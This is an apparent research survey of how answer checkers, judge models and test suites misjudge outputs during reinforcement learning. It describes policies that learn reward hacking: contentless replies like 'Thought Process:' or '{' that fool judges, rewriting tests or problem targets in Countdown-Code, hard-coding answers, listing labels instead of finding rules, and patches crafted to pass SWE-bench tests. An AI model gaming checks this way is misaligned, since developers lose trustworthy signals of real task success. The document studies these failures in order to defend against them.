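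These percentages don't predict how many correct answers a model would lose credit for in training, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions tested. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four rates aren't based on exactly the same rewrites.

The audit also looked for false positives by changing each reference answer by one. Three checkers rejected all of these wrong answers. The one that combines string, numerical and symbolic rules accepted some, because its numerical rule accepts an answer *a* for a reference *g* whenever

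$$\frac{|a - g|}{|g|} \le 0.0001$$

A question might ask how many three-digit numbers there are. The answer is 999 − 100 + 1 = 900, and a common mistake is to forget the final 1 and answer 899. The checker rejects 899 because the relative difference, 1/900 or about 0.0011, is above its tolerance of 0.0001. For five-digit numbers, the same mistake gives 89,999 instead of 90,000, and the checker accepts it because the relative difference is only about 0.000011. The checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. In Xin's results, it accepted all 206 wrong answers with a reference of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with a smaller one, so the 16% average doesn't represent either group.

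A policy could not use this bug to avoid doing mathematics, because its answer must still be within 0.01% of the correct one. But training would not penalise small counting errors when the numbers are large, and an answer rounded to five significant figures would always earn the full reward. Xin did no training runs, so the size of this effect is unknown. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number would remove the bug.

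### What rejected answers cost

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. They judged the checkers against verdicts from GPT-4o, which closely matched human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. They reported *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

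On four sets of mathematics problems, every checker had a precision of at least 0.99. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, so in the worst case more than a fifth of the correct answers received no reward. On a general science set that includes physics and finance, precision stayed at 0.98 or higher, but recall fell to 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35. Recall in mathematics was also lower on answers from stronger models, apparently because they solve problems whose answers are harder to write in a standard form.

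These rejections made training moderately less effective. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with a rule-based checker, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.0% across six benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked every answer that the rules had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. On the science set, adding a different model as the second checker raised the score on a graduate-level test from 41.4% to 45.0%.

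*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based checkers and found that a strong model helps most when the answers are hard to verify. A policy can partly adapt to a strict checker by changing how it formats its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to add the box command because Math-Verify rewarded it, a change that does little harm.

No checker can correct a wrong answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

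### Why rules reject and judges accept

Most errors by a rule-based checker are false negatives, or correct answers marked wrong. The checker accepts an answer only if it finds a match, which rarely happens by chance when the answer is wrong. But it can miss a correct answer written in one of many possible notations, and it treats anything it can't parse as a mismatch. The off-by-one bug instead caused false positives, because the tolerance loosened the definition of a match.

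The developer usually gives a judge model the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and asks for a yes or a no. The model predicts that word from everything in the prompt, so features of the response unrelated to its correctness can influence the prediction. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the MATH benchmark in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

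Researchers have proposed two explanations for why judges are so lenient. Huang and colleagues point out that many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a response can steer that reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves, then compare their own solution with the reference and ignore the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves a judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for contentless replies then dropped from 87.6% to zero on grade-school word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

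The first explanation can't be complete, because the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main tests failed badly even though they had to answer yes or no without reasoning. Asking for reasoning first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts made Qwen2.5-72B somewhat harder to fool but Qwen2.5-7B much easier to fool.

### A training run that collapsed onto two words

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on a broad set of questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 further questions, 94.26% of its outputs were only the words "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

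The researchers then gave a range of judges ten replies with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", as answers to five sets of questions. They also compared the judges' verdicts on ordinary answers with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Judge | Contentless replies accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with humans on ordinary answers |
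|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Agreement with humans is a poor guide to whether a judge can be fooled. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted more than four times as many contentless replies. The agreement test used answers from a model attempting the problems, and such answers almost never consist of only a colon. Stronger commercial judges could also be fooled. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems.

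Huang and colleagues saw the same mismatch during training. They fine-tuned a small judge, which made it more accurate on their test set. But when they used it to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the policy learned to output a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same outputs became less favorable. Putting the rule-based checker first gave no protection, because it rejected each "{" and passed it to the judge, which could still award the full reward. A run with xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give a verdict without writing out reasoning, showed no sign of hacking.

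Developers can train a judge to resist replies like these. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table, by adding 20,000 training examples in which the response was only the opening sentence of a solution and the correct verdict was no. They didn't use it to train a policy, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a hardened judge in training. The hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found short replies that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

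### Newer judges and the flaws a policy finds

Some newer judges do much better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of reply that contain no solution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify-0.5B, a much smaller and older model, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems, so resistance depends on more than size or age.

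Lyu and colleagues also asked which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They predicted that it would be the one with the highest *exposure*, the number of rewards the flaw would yield per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs per step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of outputs in which the policy produces the reply, and *f* is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose 2% of outputs are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 0.5% are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90% of them. The exposures are about 3.1 and 1.2, so the policy should exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

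In the main experiment, 12 of 36 training runs led to exploitation. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced replies that exploited a flaw (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them more often. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. A judge that isn't exploited in one training run may therefore still be exploited by another policy.

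Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. If a contentless reply is the only one of eight outputs that the judge accepts, it gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 for each accepted output when the judge accepts six.

An audit of this kind covers only the replies that someone thought to include. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a different exploit, which appeared in a training run where a judge model compared the agent's actions with reference actions. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its messages until the judge accepted wrong actions. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this.

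### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a checker that never misjudges a final answer would reward some bad mathematics. One problem in the MATH dataset asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. A model trained with RLVR described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), gave it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculated an area of 4.5. Two of those corners lie outside the region, which is actually a square with diagonals of length 3. Its area is 3 × 3 / 2, which is also 4.5.

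*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives this solution as an example of how training made a model's reasoning longer and more detailed. Like a lucky error, a blind guess can earn the reward, and on a multiple-choice question with four options it does so a quarter of the time. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a question about magnets after claiming that two facing south poles attract each other.

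Yu and colleagues studied two other properties of written reasoning. The first is whether the model's answer depends on it. They cut the reasoning off after each token *k*, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability *p*ₖ that it gave its eventual answer. *Causal importance* is the average distance between these probabilities and the probability *p*_T after the full reasoning of *T* tokens:

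$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

The second property, *sufficiency*, is whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts produce the same answer.

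Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. By the end of one run, Llama 3.2-3B was writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, instead of reasoning.

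Results were more encouraging in competition mathematics. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This is probably because a small model has to work through these problems, whereas it can learn to solve many of the puzzles directly. Rewarding the answer therefore seems to encourage useful reasoning when the problem requires it. But that doesn't make the reasoning valid, since a reader who follows the triangle argument will also arrive at 4.5.

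### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Yu and colleagues also tried adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Both scores rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. But calculating sufficiency requires a judge model, and a policy could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning. They checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

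A more direct approach is to reward each step using a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models are learned and can be hacked, unlike a sound check of the final answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when its responses were reworded. The policy had partly learned to write in a style that the model scored highly. Adding this kind of reward covers more of the intended task but gives up some of the answer check's precision. Lean can check every step without a learned judge, but only for problems that somebody has formalized.

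How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. A well-configured answer checker can be a faithful reward for a product that returns only a number, and its remaining errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, which slow training down. The same reward leaves out much of the task if the product is a tutor whose students read the working, or a system whose operators check the reasoning for signs of trouble. A developer can still train on it, but people must then read the solutions as part of the audit before release, because rechecking only the answers would have passed the triangle solution.

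## Training experiments with checkers known to be wrong

In an ordinary training run, only the verifier checks the outputs, so nobody knows which wrong outputs it rewarded. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of the run is not enough to identify them. Some researchers therefore choose tasks where a program can compute the true verdict exactly, train a model on a flawed verdict, and record both scores throughout training.

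### One group of eight outputs

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one problem. Two are correct, and the verifier accepts them. It also accepts one of the six wrong answers. The group then has three rewards of 1 and five of 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. GRPO gives each output one of two advantages:

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

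The two correct answers and the false positive each get +1.29, so a third of the upward push goes to a wrong answer. The error also weakens the push towards each correct answer, which would have received +1.73 if the verifier had rejected all six wrong answers.

One such group has little effect. Over many groups, the updates caused by random errors mostly cancel out, while those caused by systematic errors add up.

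### Random errors

The prediction that random errors only slow learning while *J* is positive comes from an equation that Rad and colleagues derived. Let *p* be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, *p* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. At *J* = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. At *J* = 0, nothing changes on average, and below 0, wrong outputs come to dominate.

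Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the full test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Held-out problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
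| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model got better or worse as predicted. It improved even when the verifier accepted 70% of wrong programs, and it lost almost all of its ability when *J* was just below 0.

In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the group arithmetic suggests why. In a group of eight with one correct output, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong outputs will typically pass the correct one and five of the seven wrong ones, and each of those six gets an advantage of only +0.58. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct outputs usually gives the group no reward, but three times in ten it passes only the correct output, which then gets +2.65. Over many such groups, the correct output's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by an average of about 0.67 with the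 lenient verifier and 0.91 with the strict one. Rad and colleagues' formulas for the late stage of training predict the opposite order, but a policy that solves a fifth of its problems is far from that stage.

For the same reason, the experiment can't confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, before accuracy had settled, and they left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that some wrong outputs remain however long training runs, and that a lower *J* leaves more of them.

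Other experiments with random errors fit less well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH after the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same problems from completely random rewards, where *J* is 0, and 29.1 points from correct ones. So a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward carried any information. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the problems, since it could often complete them from their opening words.

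Real errors may not be independent either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on Qwen2.5 outputs in the same group, though this may be because some problems are harder to mark than others.

### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used checkers with planted errors that followed a rule. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model trained for 500 steps with a close variant of GRPO, and only the checker changed between runs. At the start, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

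| What the checker got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

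Each model learned a style that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. The model rewarded for "Certainly" wrote a cheerful opening followed by mostly correct arithmetic. Soon every output contained the word and passed, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The model rewarded for "python" wrote Python code it could not run, then made up a result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637.

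To predict which patterns do this, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*. They take the outputs *S*ₜ that contain the trigger and average the advantages *A*\* that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

In the group of eight, a perfect checker would give the two correct outputs an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. If the trigger appeared in both correct outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage would be (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.96. If it appeared only in wrong outputs, its conditional advantage would be −0.58. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in correct outputs.

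How often the trigger appears before training matters too. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern, with true reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Phrase the checker accepted | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
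| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule as conditional advantage times initial frequency. This works as a general guide, since a phrase is most dangerous when it is common and goes with bad work, but it doesn't predict the size of the damage. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was twice as common at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, while with "let me verify" it learned to solve the problems without using the phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about loopholes that a policy hits once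 in ten thousand attempts.

The false reward also has to be dependable for the policy to exploit it. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. The trigger then earned 0.5 on average, so doing the arithmetic earned more once the policy could solve more than half its problems. When the checker accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

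These experiments also show that a developer learns little about how training will turn out from a checker's initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the window of the checker that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

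False negatives that followed a pattern did much less harm, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but their outputs would not suit a developer who wanted readable English.

When the trigger was "Certainly", using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to bring accuracy close to normal. When it was "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

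### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Developers are more likely to build a checker that tests for something that usually goes with success than one that rewards the word "python". In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the model reads a description of several trains, some travelling east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

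The checker applies the model's rule to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. It cannot require one particular wording, because many rules are logically equivalent. A model can instead list the label for each train ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on), which gets every label right but would be useless for a new train.

Helff and colleagues built a second checker that gives the trains and cars new names before it applies the rule. A rule like "has a red car" still works after the renaming, but any rule that mentions train 0 fails. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one on each checker, and scored each copy with both checkers.

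In the run that used the original checker, the training reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the run that used the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This does not quite show that the second model always found general rules, because a rule that picks out each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would also pass the renaming checker.

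The same shortcut appears in released models, sometimes disguised as a rule, such as one saying that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano listed labels or did something equivalent 368 times, and GPT-5 did so 4 times. GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did it. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, and they differ in many other ways. Two open models provide a more informative comparison. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer period of RLVR, took 13.

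*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar loss on a different task, in which 4-billion-parameter models explain the decisions of an automatic gate. The gate's rules are written in code, so each explanation can be checked exactly. In every replication run, training on a verifier that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact verifier.

### A checker within the policy's reach

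Sometimes the model being trained can change the checker. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task where this is possible. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 26 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 7 + 5. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate program that the model can't edit checks the answer against the original problem.

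Khalifa and colleagues first applied RLVR directly to eight ordinary instruction-tuned models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues exposed those six models to some cheating before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions at this stage. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test in its own files, which is a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats.

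After the fine-tuning, all six models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the test. Their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, while their true performance collapsed. The cheating rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned on the same solutions, stayed near zero, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

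To confirm that the cheats were responsible, the researchers removed them from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model was solving about 78% of the problems by the end. In further runs with 2,000 solutions, the researchers varied only the share of cheats. Three smaller models all began cheating later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

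Prior exposure may also affect how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through RLVR alone, always changed the problem. But these are different models, so exposure may not explain the difference.

The behavior carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to identify which solutions that passed the visible tests had merely hard-coded the expected answers. Among Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions, the hard-coded share rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. GPT-5 nano's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

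*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task in a separate project, where a policy trained only on the editable test also quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a learned reward for resembling demonstrations kept cheating low, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheats.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The verifiers discussed so far had either planted errors or an obvious loophole. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined the effects of errors in an existing test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and many wrong programs pass them. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per problem.

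Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward for half the copies and the extra tests for the other half. Everything else was the same, and each reward was used in five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analysis and the criterion for a harmful effect before seeing the results.

Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original, leaky tests than with the better ones. On held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, the version trained with the better tests scored 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a negligible loss.

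Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The others mostly failed because of faulty extra tests, unclear conventions or time limits. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training on those groups reinforced only programs that failed them.

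Yet the share of rewards that went to such programs did not grow during training. The starting models already made the same mistakes. The most persistent source of wrong programs produced 55 different ones, with no sign that the policy had settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to exploit the checker. In a follow-up with two other model families, the share still hadn't grown after 800 steps, although one of those tests could have missed a modest increase.

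The experiment had limited ability to detect harm, because training improved the held-out scores by less than three points even with the better tests. It would have revealed a collapse, but a reward that weakened learning by a fifth would have lowered the scores by only about half a point. Zhang also found a loss of 1.6 points on the 47 held-out problems for which the starting model had written at least one program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. A second model family showed the reverse, so the loss may be noise.

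### Why these results are compatible

The leaky tests and the "python" checker were each consistent about which wrong outputs they accepted, so randomness does not explain the difference between them. They differ in how widely a trick can be used. "Python" earned the reward on every problem, so each success made the same behaviour more likely on all the others. A buggy program that passes one problem's three tests earns nothing on the next problem. To earn such rewards deliberately, the policy would have to predict which cases each set of tests had missed, and it never encountered a general way to do that.

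Moya and colleagues give a condition for when accepted errors spread. It assumes a smooth, idealised form of training and a verifier that accepts every correct output. Divide the outputs into correct ones *G*, accepted errors *H* and rejected outputs *N*. For each group, let *s* be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely, and let *q* be the share of accepted outputs that are errors. Then *q* grows exactly when

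$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The left-hand term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour errors over correct outputs. It is negative if learning the task makes errors rarer relative to correct outputs. The term with *q* is never negative, and it grows as a larger share of the rewards goes to errors, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation.

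Moya and colleagues did not calculate this for the experiments above, but it suggests a shared explanation. An honest program with a subtle bug comes from nearly the same behaviour as a correct one. Training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, so *s*_H is close to *s*_G and both terms are small. That would keep the share of errors flat, as Zhang found. Writing fake Python output is very different from doing arithmetic, so the gap between the two directions is large, and a common trigger also makes *q* large. For a rare phrase that goes with bad work, *q* is small and the other term is negative, so the phrase becomes less frequent.

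Countdown-Code also examines whether the policy ever tries to exploit the checker. A model can pass every problem by rewriting the test, but six of the eight models hardly tried this until they had seen examples. Seeing about 190 cheating solutions among 15,599 was enough to make two of those six start.

### From small models to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, short tasks and 400 to 1,500 training steps. Egashira and colleagues repeated theirs on a 32-billion-parameter model for 250 steps and saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found few trained policies larger than that, and no training studies of verifiers for agents that use tools over many steps.

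GRPO gives a false positive the same advantage as a correct answer, whatever the model's size. Size may affect how often the model produces false positives and how well it can do without them. A stronger model solves more problems honestly, which may be why GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts on the train puzzles than GPT-5 nano. But a stronger model can also find more ways to cheat, and frontier developers train on harder problems, where models rarely earn rewards honestly. Frontier coding agents have tampered with their tests, so the behaviour in Countdown-Code is not limited to small models.

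Longer tasks may also make leaky tests more dangerous. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the tests and doing the task grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. A policy that writes a whole application has more chances to find a general trick than one that writes a ten-line function. Zhang explicitly declines to extend the reassuring result to larger models or longer runs.

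The results that showed harm therefore generalize more easily than the one that didn't. One training run that collapsed after the verifier's error rate started low is enough to show that a low error rate doesn't make a verifier safe. The finding that a leaky test suite did almost no harm applies only to models and tasks like those Zhang tested, so a developer with a larger model would have to repeat the comparison. Thresholds, such as a trigger being harmless at 6% of outputs but ruinous at 13%, probably hold only for the models and tasks that produced them.

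## Software fixes graded by test suites

Coding agents train on much larger tasks than the ten-line functions in Zhang's experiment. In a typical task, the agent gets the whole codebase of a real software project and has to fix a problem that a user reported. The reward comes from running tests, and the project's developers usually wrote the important ones when they fixed the problem themselves. They were checking a single fix that they already understood, and other people read the code before accepting it. When the same tests serve as a reward, they have to work for any fix an agent might produce, without anyone reading the code.

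### How a past fix becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, established the usual method. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A pull request is a proposed change, which a project's maintainers merge into the code if they approve of it. The researchers kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and also changed the project's tests. After they had discarded those that would not install or run properly, 2,294 remained. Each became a task with four parts:

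- **The starting code** is the project as it stood just before the fix, on average about 438,000 lines.
- **The issue text** is the user's original report, on average 195 words long.
- **The hidden tests** include at least one that fails on the starting code and passes after the fix. Many others pass both before and after, and they check that existing features still work.
- **The gold patch** is the fix that the maintainers merged. It changes 33 lines on average.

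The agent receives only the starting code and the issue text. After it finishes editing, a program runs the hidden tests, and the agent succeeds only if every test passes. In 60% of the tasks, just one test fails before the fix and passes after it. That is the only test that checks whether the agent resolved the issue, since the others pass even if the agent changes nothing.

Two later benchmarks use the same format. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that require longer changes, and people wrote a list of requirements for each one. Developers also build training sets this way. SWE-smith, for example, inserts a bug into working code, so the gold patch reverses the bug.

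Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe how the parts of a good task should fit together. Write *B* for the set of behaviours that each part pins down:

$$B(\text{tests}) \subseteq B(\text{task text}) \subseteq B(\text{gold patch})$$

The tests check only some of what the text requires, so a patch can pass while breaking a requirement that no test covers, which is a false positive. The gold patch does everything the text requires, but it also reflects choices the text left open, such as the wording of an error message. A test that checks one of these choices will reject a correct fix that made a different one, which is a false negative.

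Both errors are likely when the tests come from a pull request. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write such tests to check a specific change, not to set a standard any correct solution could meet.

### Wrong fixes that pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tasks whose tests accept a wrong fix. The study covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the web framework Django or the astronomy library Astropy. For each task, an attacker model received the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the answer it must not give. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

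With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, and they covered 14 of the 49 tasks. A passing patch may be correct, whatever the attacker intended, so Rajan first compared the text of each one's changes with the gold patch. If they differed, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both patches. A task counts as *hackable* if some passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on at least one input. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the gold patch or a trivial rewording of it. The other 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the 49, were hackable.

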